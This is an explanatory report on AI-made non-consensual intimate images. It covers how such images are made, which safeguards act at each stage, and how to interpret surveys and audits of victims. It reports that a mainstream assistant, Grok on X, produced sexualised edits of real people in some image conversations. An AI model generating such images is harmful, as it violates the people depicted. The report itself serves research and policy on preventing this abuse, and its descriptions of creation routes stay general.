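# Which safeguards against synthetic intimate images to put first: what research on victims shows

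## Synthetic intimate images and the choice of safeguards

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Newspapers usually call such images deepfakes, a word that a Reddit user coined in 2017, when members of the site used face-swapping software to make nude pictures of female celebrities. That software took considerable skill to use. Today almost anyone can make a comparable picture from one ordinary photograph in a few minutes, and the people pictured include the makers' teachers, classmates, colleagues and friends.

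Several kinds of organisation can act against synthetic intimate images. The developer of an image model can train it to refuse certain requests, and a social media platform can remove images and block copies. App stores and payment companies can stop doing business with the services that produce the images. A legislature can make the acts criminal or give victims a right to sue. Because developers have limited staff and legislatures have limited time, each has to decide what to do first. So far the choice has tended to follow the news. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, observe that cases involving public figures have largely shaped recent laws, which mostly leave the underlying tools alone. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, argue that existing interventions are hard to compare because they target different technologies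 and use inconsistent terms. Research on victims offers a common measure, since it records how the images affected people.

### Forms of image-based sexual abuse

Synthetic intimate images are one part of image-based sexual abuse, which means taking, creating or sharing nude or sexual images of someone without consent, or threatening to share them. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, broke it into five acts for a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. They asked whether, since the respondent turned 18, anyone had:

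- taken a nude or sexual photo or video of them without permission;
- created an image that digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way;
- stolen a nude or sexual image from their device or online account;
- threatened to post, send or show such an image;
- posted, sent or shown one without permission.

The "creating" category includes synthetic intimate images, but its wording also covers pictures altered by hand in Photoshop, so a "yes" does not establish that AI was involved. Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, found the same blurring across the 64 articles they analysed, and they blame it for much of the difficulty in estimating how common synthetic images are. One offender may also commit several of the acts. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes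 a teacher who found synthetic sexual images of herself on the phone of a student who had secretly taken photos up other teachers' skirts.

AI adds an act that the survey's list leaves out, the threat to create a synthetic intimate image. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) include it in their definition in *There is nothing fake about the harm*. Someone making this threat needs only a picture from a social media profile, whereas someone threatening to share a real photograph normally has to take, steal or receive it first. Advice never to send anyone a nude photo therefore doesn't protect against this threat.

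In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain that in law, "non-consensual intimate imagery" refers to adults and requires a real, identifiable person. Sexual abuse imagery of anyone under 18 falls under separate law because a child cannot consent, and some statutes cover such images even when they show no real child. Many researchers now avoid the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" traditionally implies consent.

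### Three ways of making the images

The easiest way to make a synthetic intimate image is to use a nudification service, a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image. The customer uploads a picture, typically pays with credits, and needs no technical knowledge. The operators depend on other companies. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind synthetic intimate images into 11 categories, which include the search engines, advertising platforms and app stores where customers find nudification services, and the web hosts and payment processors that keep those services running. Each of these outside companies could intervene.

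A mainstream assistant is a general-purpose AI product that can also generate or edit images and runs on its company's own servers. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can watch for abusive requests and block the results, but it can fail to do so. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) reports that about 3 percent of Grok's image conversations on the social network X ended in a synthetic intimate image, counting pictures that made clothing more revealing as well as those that removed it. Developers have difficulty deciding which edits to block because legitimate photo editors also routinely replace parts of photos and change outfits. Mai and colleagues treat separating nudification from ordinary editing as an unsolved technical problem.

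The remaining way to make these images starts from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once a user has downloaded it, the developer can no longer control it or see what it produces. To reproduce one person's likeness, users often add a small file (often called a LoRA) that adapts the model and can be trained on a few photographs. These files also circulate separately from the model. Medeiros and colleagues counted 156 of them, made to reproduce the likenesses of 141 women celebrities, in five and a half months of posts on the anonymous forum 4chan. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, traced most of the synthetic sexual videos in their own 4chan sample to a single open-weight video model.

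These ways of making images attract different people. Medeiros and colleagues found that the 4chan threads dealt mainly with models, add-ons and technical help, while the Reddit forums they studied tended to promote commercial services. A safeguard that stops a teenager with a phone app may not hinder an experienced forum user. The routes may also be connected, since nudification services could be running on open-weight models. The services seldom disclose which model they use, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection. If many of the services do run on open-weight models, a decision about releasing such a model also affects people who will never download one.

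When one tool or site closes, some of the abuse moves to another, which researchers call displacement. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned AI models that depict real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another host, according to 404 Media reporting that Ding and colleagues cite. Medeiros and colleagues still take the ban as evidence that a hosting company can act effectively. The ban may have been effective despite the re-uploads, which show that determined users kept their files but not how many casual users followed them to the new host.

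### One case from photograph to harm

The BBC's *Woman's deepfake betrayal by close friend* describes the case of Hannah Grundy, a schoolteacher in Sydney. One February night, she followed a link in an anonymous email to a web page about herself. A close friend from university had collected photographs from her private social media accounts. Her privacy settings did not stop him because she had given him access. He altered the pictures to show her naked, bound and assaulted, and posted them in a public thread that grew to more than 600 images. The page also included her full name, her Instagram handle, the suburb where she lived and a poll on how visitors would like to abuse her. The same site held images of at least 60 other women.

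Grundy and her partner compared the women's lists of friends, narrowed them to three suspects within four hours, and worked out who was responsible. The police took much longer, and the couple spent more than A$20,000, partly on a lawyer and a forensic analyst, before a new detective took over and officers raided the man's house. Australia's online safety regulator could only help take the images down. When police arrested him in 2022, no Australian law specifically covered creating or sharing such images, so prosecutors charged him with the general offence of using a telecommunications service to menace, harass or cause offence. He received a nine-year sentence, which he said he would challenge. Grundy still pays a company to search the web for copies.

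Synthetic intimate images can harm the people they depict even if they may never have been published. In Minnesota, a man used a nudification service on photos from the private Facebook pages of about 80 women, several of whom had known him for years. His estranged wife found the results on his computer and told one of the women, according to a CNBC investigation that Newsio republished. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) reports that the images existed only on that computer, so laws against distribution did not apply. But the women told a legislative committee that the images were on the internet and that they would never find every copy, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*. After the discovery, one woman was afraid to leave her house for weeks. She also had to inform her employer's human resources staff,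 and she expects to do the same in every future job.

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* reports interviews with ten perpetrators, all of whom had both made and shared images. They most often sent the images by direct message to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to their own friends. Ten people who agreed to an interview cannot represent all offenders, but their accounts suggest that much of the sharing happens in private, where no moderator sees it.

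The table sets the main safeguards against these stages.

| Stage | In the model | On platforms | In law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source photo | None | Privacy settings | Little |
| Creation | Refusals and output filters; filtering of training data | App stores that remove nudification apps; model-sharing sites that ban models of real people | Offences of creating images; bans on nudification services |
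| Private keeping or sharing | None | Reports from recipients | Offences of sharing or threatening to share |
| Public posting | Watermarks that help to trace an image to a model | Reporting and removal | Deadlines for removal |
| Copies | None | Hash matching | Duties to look for identical copies |
| Discovery by the victim | None | Reports from the victim | Police investigation; lawsuits |

Safeguards in the model act almost entirely when an image is created. They can spare a victim everything that follows, but once an image exists they can do little more than help trace it. Platforms have the most power over public posting and copies. Their main tool against copies is hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a known image with those of new uploads so that the platform can block reposts. It doesn't catch a newly made image of the same woman, because that image has a different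 fingerprint. Mai and colleagues find no equivalent tool for taking down the models that produce such images.

The law can act at nearly every stage, but its coverage depends on where the victim lives. In England and Wales it is now an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, to share one, to threaten to share one, or to supply a tool intended for making them. United States federal law covers distribution and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but does not cover creation or possession. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly target companies or developers as well as individuals. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that prohibits website and app owners from letting users nudify pictures of identifiable people.

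Discovery is last in the table, but it can happen at any point or never. Removal on request cannot begin until somebody finds the image and reports it. Grundy found out because a stranger wrote to her, and the Minnesota women found out because a marriage had broken down.

### Harm prevented as the measure

The simplest way to compare safeguards is to count images blocked or removed, and it misleads. A moderator who deletes 599 of the 600 pictures in Grundy's thread has an excellent removal rate, and if the one that remains carries her name and suburb, she is hardly safer. Counts also confuse producers with victims. The most prolific producer in the data of Cui and colleagues made 780 of the 24,105 items they identified, a figure compatible with 780 victims or with one. Nor do equal numbers of victims imply equal harm: in the ten-country survey men and women reported image-based sexual abuse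 at almost the same rate, yet women reported worse consequences. Image counts still have a use, for instance in showing a developer whether a new filter works, but the quantity to compare across safeguards is the harm that each one prevents. In rough form:

*harm prevented = people affected × severity weight × share of cases the safeguard can reach × share of those cases it stops, after displacement*

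A severity weight is a number that sets how much one case counts compared with another when harms are added up. Choosing one requires deciding how much to count images that the victim never discovers. A survey of victims in effect gives these images a weight of zero, and some victims who do know about their images make light of those that stay private. One Dutch woman told Umbach and colleagues that she saw no problem because the man had kept his footage of her to himself. The Minnesota testimony supports the opposite view, and Mai and colleagues regard generating an image as a fresh violation. The lower the weight on hidden images, the higher removal ranks relative to safeguards at creation. Even at a weight of zero, hidden images still carry a risk of harm because any of them may come to light later.

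Filling in the formula means answering six questions, roughly in this order.

1. How many people does the abuse affect? A self-report survey, which asks people whether something has happened to them or whether they have done it, can estimate this, but victims can report only what they have found out.
2. Who are they? A content audit collects images, posts or websites and counts who is depicted. It can include victims who know nothing, though only those whose images the auditors can get at.
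3. How badly does it hurt them? The answer supplies the severity weights.
4. Who makes the images? A former partner, a classmate and a stranger on a forum respond to different deterrents.
5. By which route do they make them? A filter in a mainstream assistant has no effect on an image from a nudification service that runs some other model.
6. What effect does the safeguard have? A platform can report how many requests it refused, but the formula needs the number of people whom nobody then went on to depict by other means.

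## How to read surveys of how many people are affected

The formula for harm prevented starts with the number of people affected, but surveys give several figures for it. The ten-country survey of adults alone gives 22.6, 8.0, 2.2 and 1.2 percent. None of these is a mistake, and all four come from the same respondents. Each counts a different set of answers, so a figure is of little use to readers who don't know what respondents had to say yes to.

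### Four figures from one survey

In May and June 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults, roughly 1,600 to 1,800 each in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six European countries (Poland, Spain, France, Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands). It drew them from its panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, and set quotas so that each national sample resembled the population in age, gender and region. The researchers corrected the remaining mismatches by giving slightly more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. For figures across all ten countries, they also weighted each country by its population.

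Quotas and weights correct a sample only for the traits they cover. Panel members learned the topic at the start and could leave, so people with painful experiences may have dropped out. In the South Korean sample, 15 percent described themselves as bisexual, against 3 to 7 percent elsewhere, which the researchers thought might mean that some kinds of people had declined to take part.

Umbach and colleagues published the two larger figures in 2025. The two smaller ones come from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the answers about deepfakes.

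| Share of all respondents | What the respondent reported | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 22.6% | At least one of the five acts of image-based sexual abuse | About two thirds of these people reported no altered image |
| 8.0% | Someone had created an image that digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way | Mixes AI images with pictures edited by hand |
| 2.2% | Altered content in the form of a video, which the respondent identified as a deepfake, and which someone had created, shared or threatened to share | Misses still images and anyone who was unsure |
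| 1.2% | The same, counting creation only | Also misses people who reported only sharing or a threat |

The denominator in every row is all respondents, including people who never saw the follow-up questions. It also includes people who ticked "prefer not to say" for all five acts (0.9 to 3.0 percent, depending on the country), so a refusal counts as a no.

The drop from 8.0 to 2.2 percent comes from the follow-up questions, which asked only people who had reported an altered image whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Elsewhere the questionnaire described deepfake pornography as the use of AI to put someone's face on a pornographic actor. A nude still from a nudification service is not a video, so neither 2.2 nor 1.2 percent includes images made by the easiest method. If everyone answered accurately, between 1.2 and 8.0 percent of adults knew in mid-2023 of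 an AI-made sexual image of themselves. A charity planning a helpline for every kind of image-based sexual abuse can use 22.6 percent, but a developer considering a filter against nudification needs a figure for AI-made stills and videos together, which the survey doesn't provide.

The deepfake answers also look inconsistent. In total, 1.2 percent of respondents reported creation, 1.3 percent posting or sending, and 1.2 percent threats, while 2.2 percent reported at least one of the three. About 1 percent therefore reported posting, sending or a threat without reporting creation, although an image has to exist before anyone can post it. Either most of these people faced threats from someone who had no image, or some respondents reported the act that had hurt them but not the creation that must have come first. In the second case, 1.2 percent is too low even as a measure of creation.

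The questions covered everything since the respondent turned 18, so a woman whose classmates made images of her only when she was 16 should answer no. A 19-year-old is reporting on one year and a 60-year-old on 42, though the technology did not exist for most of that time. Lifetime figures also cannot show whether a safeguard has worked, because a person depicted in 2021 will still answer yes in 2030. Tracking progress requires asking about the past year.

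Rates of any image-based sexual abuse range from 13.6 percent in Poland to 29.8 percent in Mexico. Seven of the ten countries fall below 19 percent, but the populous United States and Mexico pull the combined figure up. A plain average of the ten would be 19.5 percent. For deepfake videos, rates range from 0.7 percent in Belgium to 3.7 percent in Australia. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, since Belgium's margin of error (0.4 to 1.2 percent) is well below Australia's (2.8 to 4.7 percent). The margins for Poland (0.9 percent) and Spain (1.4 percent) overlap, so ranking those two would be meaningless.

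These figures date from the middle of 2023, when only 28 percent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography. They are a baseline, but they are too old to show how many adults have such images made of them now.

### Surveys of young people

The most widely quoted figure for children comes from a press statement, UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). According to the statement, at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries the figure was 1 child in 25, or one in a typical classroom. The statement does not include the question asked or the results by country.

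Both are in the appendix of a longer publication from the same project, *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), by UNICEF Innocenti. Innocenti is the research office of the UN children's agency, and it ran the project with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of groups that work against the sexual exploitation of children. In each country the project surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, and one parent of each, in a household sample designed to represent the nation. The children heard the question "In the past year, how often have these things happened to you?" and then a list of experiences, including "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me." The possible answers were never, rarely, sometimes, often and very often, and the analysts counted everything except "never" as a yes.

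The appendix gives a total of 1.1 million affected children in nine countries, based on answers from 2024 and 2025. The 1-in-25 figure is close to the shares in the Dominican Republic (4.1 percent) and North Macedonia (4.3 percent). But the average across the nine countries is 2 percent, or 1 in 50, and the share in Montenegro is 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250.

Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86 percent of the 1.1 million because they have the most children. In Pakistan, 1.2 percent of about 1,000 children said yes, so roughly a dozen children are the basis for an estimate of 280,000, and each represents about 23,000. Even if they came from a simple random sample, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 150,000 to 490,000. A household survey is less precise than that because it usually interviews children in clusters of neighbouring homes. The total is good evidence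 that the abuse affects very large numbers of children, but poor evidence that the number was 1.1 million rather than 800,000.

UNICEF Innocenti also estimates that 20 million children in 21 countries suffered sexual exploitation or abuse through digital technology in a single year. That total excludes AI-made images because the project asked about them only in its second round of surveys. The accompanying "1 in 5" is an average of 18 percent that gives Montenegro the same weight as Indonesia. Dividing the estimated number of victims by the estimated number of internet-using children in the 21 countries gives about 16 percent, nearer 1 in 6. UNICEF Innocenti weights countries equally, while Umbach and colleagues weight them by population. Neither method is wrong, but their averages are not directly comparable.

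The appendix shows that in seven of the nine countries, more children reported that someone had made a sexual image of them with AI than reported that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission. Across all nine, the estimates are 1.1 million children for AI-made images and 0.8 million for images shared without permission. In most of the countries the difference comes from a few answers, but its direction makes sense because a fake requires only an ordinary photograph.

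The usual source for the United States is *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Six percent, or 1 in 17, had been the target of deepfake nudes, and the share was the same among those aged 13 to 17. In all, 82 people said yes. A follow-up question restated their answer as "to the best of your knowledge, someone has created deepfake nudes of you", with no limit to the past year. Thorn's definition includes "sexually suggestive" material as well as explicit images.

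Thorn's 6 percent and UNICEF Innocenti's 2 percent hardly conflict, even though one is three times the other. If 2 percent of children are targets in any one year, the share who have ever been targets over five years could be anywhere from 2 percent, if the same children are targets every year, to 10 percent, if they are always different children. Thorn's respondents were also older, lived in another country and answered a broader question. Together, these factors could explain most of the difference.

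Thorn also found that 1 in 8 young people personally knew someone who had been a target while under 18. This is not a second estimate of prevalence, because one case in a school of 500 can produce 499 pupils who know a victim. An earlier Thorn survey, from 2023, is even further from a count of victims. It found that 11 percent of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Some of them had no doubt seen the pictures, and others had heard a rumour.

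### False reports of a rare event

Wrong answers can inflate a survey's estimate much more when the event is rare, because most respondents are people it never happened to. Suppose 1 percent of people are victims and know it, and researchers question 10,000 people. All 100 victims say yes, but so do 1 percent of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. The researchers count 199 yeses and publish a prevalence of 2 percent, twice the true figure, and about half of the people they count as victims were never affected. If 1 percent of the victims wrongly say no, the survey misses only one person.

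False yes answers also distort what a survey finds about victims' experiences. Researchers usually ask everyone who said yes how they felt, who did it and whether they told anyone. In this example, half of those answers would come from people who were not affected, so averages for harm or for reporting would mix real experiences with noise.

Some people answer yes when the true answer is no. People click the wrong box, some teenagers find it funny to claim something outrageous, and others place an event from two years ago in the past year. On UNICEF Innocenti's scale, a child who means "not really" might choose "rarely" and be counted as a victim. UNICEF Innocenti also notes that perpetrators sometimes threaten children without holding any compromising material. A child who believed a blackmailer's claim to have a fake image could honestly answer that someone had made one.

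If the error rates were known, a short formula would correct for them:

*true prevalence = (share who say yes − false-yes rate) ÷ (share of victims who say yes − false-yes rate)*

The false-yes rate is the share of non-victims who wrongly say yes. If it is 1 percent and every victim answers yes, correcting for it lowers 22.6 percent to 21.8, Thorn's 6 percent to 5.1, 2.2 percent to 1.2, and 1.2 percent to 0.2. The same small error rate that barely changes the figure for all image-based sexual abuse can therefore account for most of the figure for deepfakes.

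Nobody has measured how often non-victims wrongly answer yes to these questions, but the survey results limit how high that rate can be. Only 0.7 percent of Belgians reported a deepfake video, so no more than about 0.7 percent of Belgian non-victims can have reported one wrongly. In Montenegro, the limit for UNICEF Innocenti's question is 0.4 percent, though only about four respondents said yes, so chance could have affected that figure. Respondents elsewhere may be more careless or understand a translated question differently, but a false-yes rate of several percent looks unlikely.

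Researchers can also lower the rate. YouGov removed bots and people who rushed through the questionnaire, and its staff checked the written answers for nonsense. The follow-up questions helped too, because anyone who had ticked "altered image" by accident then had to confirm that it was a video and that the video was a deepfake. But those questions also excluded real victims who could not tell how the video had been made. UNICEF Innocenti's figure for AI-made images rests on a single question, which excludes fewer victims but counts more mistaken answers.

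### Victims who never learn of the image

Surveys also miss victims who don't know they are victims. If the 10,000 people in the example include 200 such victims besides the 100 who know, true prevalence is 3 percent. The survey still produces about 199 yeses, so the published figure is still 2 percent. That is two thirds of the true figure, whereas it would be twice the true figure if the 100 were the only victims.

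The number of victims who know that someone has made images of them is the least certain figure in this field. Of the 24 Thorn respondents who admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else, 27 percent, about six people, had never shared them. Umbach and colleagues point out that people who make images for sexual gratification, or to practise a technical skill, have no reason to tell the person depicted, and that much of the material circulates in closed groups. In the Minnesota case, about 80 women would have answered no to any survey asking whether they had been depicted, until one man's wife looked at his computer.

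The makers' answers give a rough check on the victims' answers. In the ten-country survey, 1.0 percent of adults said they had created deepfake pornography, and 1.2 percent knew that someone had created it of them. If each maker had depicted two adults, and no two makers had depicted the same person, 2 percent of adults would be victims and two in five of those victims would be unaware of it. The calculation is fragile, because some makers depict only celebrities or children, and makers have strong reasons not to admit what they did. Still, it shows that many victims could be unaware even if each maker depicted only a few people.

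The table applies the formula to the 2.2 percent of adults who reported a deepfake video, under different assumptions about both errors.

| False-yes rate | All victims know and say so | Half do | A quarter do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

The published margin of error for the 2.2 percent figure, 1.8 to 2.6 percent, covers only chance differences in who was sampled. The uncertainty from false yeses and unaware victims is many times wider, and a larger sample would not reduce it. False yeses have a fairly low upper limit and the number of unaware victims has none, so the true figure is more likely to be above 2.2 percent than below it. The same reasoning applies to the surveys of young people.

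Some kinds of abuse are much easier to discover than others. A threat works only if the victim hears of it, so surveys can detect nearly all threats but only a fraction of the images that someone makes and keeps private. This distorts estimates of who the victims are as well as how many there are. When schools and newspapers talk more about synthetic images, more people look for them and recognise what they find, so reported prevalence can rise even if the number of new victims does not. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking countries because a high figure may partly reflect that more children recognise abuse and feel able to talk about it.

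### Counts of images

Organisations that remove images publish another kind of figure. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual abuse images of children online and has them taken down, counted 8,029 AI-made images in 2025. This count measures something different from UNICEF Innocenti's figure of 1.1 million children, and comparing the two directly would give an absurd ratio of about 140 victims for every image.

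One child may appear in hundreds of the foundation's images, and one image may show several children. Some AI-made images show no real child, and UNICEF Innocenti notes that investigators often struggle to tell whether a child is real. The foundation can count only the images its analysts find or others report, so it misses those that stay on a classmate's phone or circulate in a private chat. If it hired more analysts or bought better search tools, it would find more images even if offenders had made no more than the year before. The count does show that the material exists, what it looks like and where analysts found it, which a survey of victims cannot show.

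Counts of incidents fall somewhere between counts of images and counts of people. UNICEF Innocenti reports that the child already knew the perpetrator in 57 percent of cases. Each case is one form of abuse that a child reported, so a child who reported three forms counts three times.

### A checklist for any prevalence figure

1. **Find the question.** It is often in an appendix, or in a different document from the press release. Check whether a picture edited by hand would count, whether a still image would, and whether a threat alone would.
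2. **Find the denominator.** A share of all respondents, a share of those who had heard of deepfakes and a share of those who had suffered some abuse can differ tenfold.
3. **Note the period and the date of the fieldwork.** Use past-year figures to judge whether things are getting better. Use lifetime figures to estimate how many people may need support. Treat anything from before 2024 as a baseline.
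4. **Ask who could not have answered.** The ten-country survey excluded everybody under 18. UNICEF Innocenti excluded children who do not use the internet, though somebody else can still photograph them.
5. **Work out how many people said yes.** Multiply the percentage by the sample size. With fewer than about thirty, the figure gives only a rough order of magnitude, however many millions the headline multiplies it into.
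6. **See how the authors combined countries.** A plain average and an average by population can differ by several points.
7. **Subtract one percentage point.** If most of the figure disappears, look for follow-up questions that would have caught false answers, or for a country where the same question drew very few yeses.
8. **Ask how a victim would have found out.** If the answer is only by accident, read the figure as a minimum, subject to the check for false answers.
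9. **Check the unit.** People, incidents, images and acquaintances of victims are four different things to count, and only the number of people belongs in the first term of the formula.

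## How to work out who is targeted and who is harmed most

Surveys and content audits give conflicting results about who the victims are. In the ten-country survey, 9.4 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. Audits of public websites find almost only women. Flynn and colleagues cite an estimate that women make up about 99 percent of the people shown in pornographic deepfake videos online. A planner who relied on only one of these sources would either design for men at least as much as for women, based on the survey, or hardly consider men, based on the audits.

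Sampling error does not explain the gap between men and women in the survey, because their margins of error (8.3 to 10.6 percent for men, 5.8 to 7.4 percent for women) do not overlap. Men also reported deepfake videos, a narrower category, more often than women did. Umbach and colleagues mention an earlier study of several countries, by another team, in which men also reported altered images more often.

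### An audit that began with a list of people

An audit that starts with images can't show how many people don't appear in any. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), Shultz, a data fellow at the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, started instead with the names of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries, about 94 percent of the total. In July 2026 a program searched for each name on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photos of women in public life. Shultz sorted the hits by what they led to: a fake image, a link to a nudification service beside the member's photo and biography, a request on a forum, or only a search record of a page that no longer existed.

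The searches linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or one woman in 14 and roughly one man in 500. After Shultz adjusted for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law, the women's odds were still 33 times the men's. The raw gap is also more than thirty to one, so those traits explain almost none of it. The multiple is imprecise because it rests on nine men. Chance could easily have produced four or seventeen men instead, which would put the multiple anywhere from about 17 to about 70.

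The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports a similar pattern in the United States, with nearly one in six women in Congress affected and one in 386 men. Shultz is also that organisation's lead researcher, so the similar result is not independent confirmation.

For most of the 147 parliamentarians, the audit found no fake sexual images or videos. Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, reports that the searches led directly to such material in 38 cases. The others are on the list because of the links, requests and leftover search records.

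A follow-up shows how much the count depends on the definition. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the 720 members of the European Parliament. They counted 46 women, one in six of the women members, and four men as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, appeared in a manipulated sexual image that was still online, or about one in 35 of the women. The largest category is 37 members counted from search records whose content nobody can now find. Some of those pages may never have held an image, because websites also use politicians' names to attract searches.

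Names are a weak way to identify people, too. Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, and seven matched real adult performers. The other 93 produced nothing, so the websites do not generate a page for every name. But seven in 100 is about the rate the audit found among women parliamentarians, and coincidental matches probably involve mostly women's names. A researcher can rule out a coincidental match when the page shows a different person, but this is much harder when only a search record remains.

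The gender gap remains without the doubtful records. Eight of the nine men appeared only in records of pages that no longer led anywhere, so at most one of the 38 victims found directly was a man. Counting only fake images would cut the number of victims by about three quarters and probably widen the gap.

The audit's other findings are less settled. Among women, cabinet ministers and party leaders faced substantially higher exposure than junior members, and exposure was no lower in countries with laws against deepfakes. But an earlier, shorter article by Shultz, also called *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, reported different preliminary results for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Seniority made little difference, and legislators were less likely to appear in deepfakes where a law banned the abuse.

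### Private people on a public forum

An audit of parliamentarians cannot show how often victims are people who are not public figures. Cui and colleagues studied a 4chan board where users can post a photograph of anyone and ask others to make a sexual image from it. They collected 3,661 threads over 41 days, from late January to early March 2026. They used software to select the sexual images, then two detectors to identify those that were wholly AI-generated and those edited to remove clothing. They also checked 200 videos by hand, found that over 98 percent were AI-made, and on that basis counted all 8,203 videos as synthetic. Together with 15,902 images, this gave 24,105 items.

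An AI model then classified each person as a celebrity or not, and a second step checked its classifications. By this measure, 55.8 percent of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier work. Among videos, the share was 60.3 percent.

The comparison with 4.7 percent overstates the change. Earlier research concentrated on a marketplace, since closed, whose rules allowed only celebrities as targets, and on websites that host add-ons, most of which reproduce famous people. Some of the rise must come from researchers looking in different places. Cui and colleagues are probably right that easier tools also matter, but their data cannot separate the two causes.

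The classifier matched human labels on 88 of 100 test images. If every mistake were a celebrity the model failed to recognise, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44 percent. If every mistake were a non-celebrity labelled as a celebrity, it would be about 68 percent. The definition of a celebrity also includes anybody with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Many such people have no lawyer, publicist or public profile outside a small community. A narrower definition would raise the share of non-celebrities.

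Users of the board also affected the mix of targets. Sixty-one of them, posting under recognisable names, supplied about a fifth of the items, and some announced which targets they would accept. One accepted only Asian people whom requesters knew "in real life" and refused celebrities. Requests peaked when the most prolific of these users opened new threads, so one person's preferences could change the totals in a 41-day sample.

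The 55.8 percent is a share of items, but the formula uses a share of people. The roughly 10,700 celebrity items depict 2,700 celebrities, or about four items per celebrity. Cui and colleagues say that each private individual appears in only a few items, but they don't give a number. If the average were two, the remaining 13,400 or so items would depict about 6,700 private people, or 71 percent of everyone depicted.

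Most requests were also for people who were not celebrities (74.8 percent of 16,876), and users fulfilled celebrity requests only slightly more often than the rest (25.2 against 21.7 percent). Cui and colleagues conclude that requesters mostly target people in their own social circles. Some threads support this, because the person making the images demanded the target's name and her relationship to the requester. But the classifier detects only whether the target is famous, so it counts a stranger's photo the same way as a classmate's.

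The researchers sorted these items by fame, which adds little to the question of gender. However, they found that 98.6 percent of the sexual add-ons made to reproduce a particular celebrity's likeness depict women.

### Why surveys and audits disagree

Mistaken or mischievous answers cannot fully explain the men's higher rate if men and women give them equally often. Suppose 2 percent of women and 0.5 percent of men are victims and know it, and 1 percent of everyone else wrongly says yes. Then 3.0 percent of women and 1.5 percent of men will say yes. The error shrinks the gap from four to one to two to one, but the women's rate is still higher. A larger error, if equal for both groups, would shrink the gap further but never reverse it, because every victim who knows it says yes, while everyone else has only a small chance of doing so.

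Correcting the published figures for a false-yes rate of 1 percent increases the ratio of the men's rate to the women's from 1.42 to 1.50. False answers could account for the whole gap only if men gave more of them than women. If 1 percent of women who were not victims said yes, about 4 percent of men who were not victims would have to do so for the true rates to be equal. Some men may have treated the question as a joke. But 4 percent is ten times the share of Montenegrin children who said yes, truthfully or not, to UNICEF Innocenti's question, so unequal errors seem to explain part of the gap at best.

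Differences in who finds out could explain more. Umbach and colleagues suggest that women may be less likely to learn that they are victims, for instance because men share the images among themselves. If all male victims knew but three in ten female victims did not, the true rates would be equal. If more than three in ten did not, the rate would be higher for women. A difference of that size is easy to believe, but it could not explain the audit's result. For women to be 33 times as likely as men to be victims and still report it less often, a male victim would have to be about 47 times as likely as a female victim to find out.

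The studies conflict mainly because they count different things. The survey question covers any digitally altered sexual image, including a crude Photoshop joke that three friends saw, while the audits cover only what appears on pornographic websites. Several of the survey's findings suggest that images of men were more often shared privately. Men were more likely than women to say they were fine with what had happened or found it funny or flattering. They also named a work colleague as the perpetrator more often (4.4 against 1.5 percent). One Australian man wrote, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh." These answers concern every form of image-based sexual abuse, so they are only suggestive about altered images. Extortion may also raise men's figures in the survey but not in the audits, because an extortionist who sends a man a fake picture doesn't need to publish it.

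The images on public websites reflect what users want to see and what their tools can make. Shultz notes that many nudification services do not work on pictures of men. That keeps men off the websites, but a colleague can still paste a man's face onto a naked body.

Both results can therefore be right. Planners should assume that nearly all the people affected are women when they design safeguards against nudification services, pornographic websites or shared add-ons. The survey is the better guide for a helpline, or for a reporting form that anyone with an altered image might use, and planners should expect men to use these services too.

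### Weighting by severity

The ten-country survey gives a rough severity weight for each sex. Umbach and colleagues asked victims which harms followed from their most significant experience. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health.

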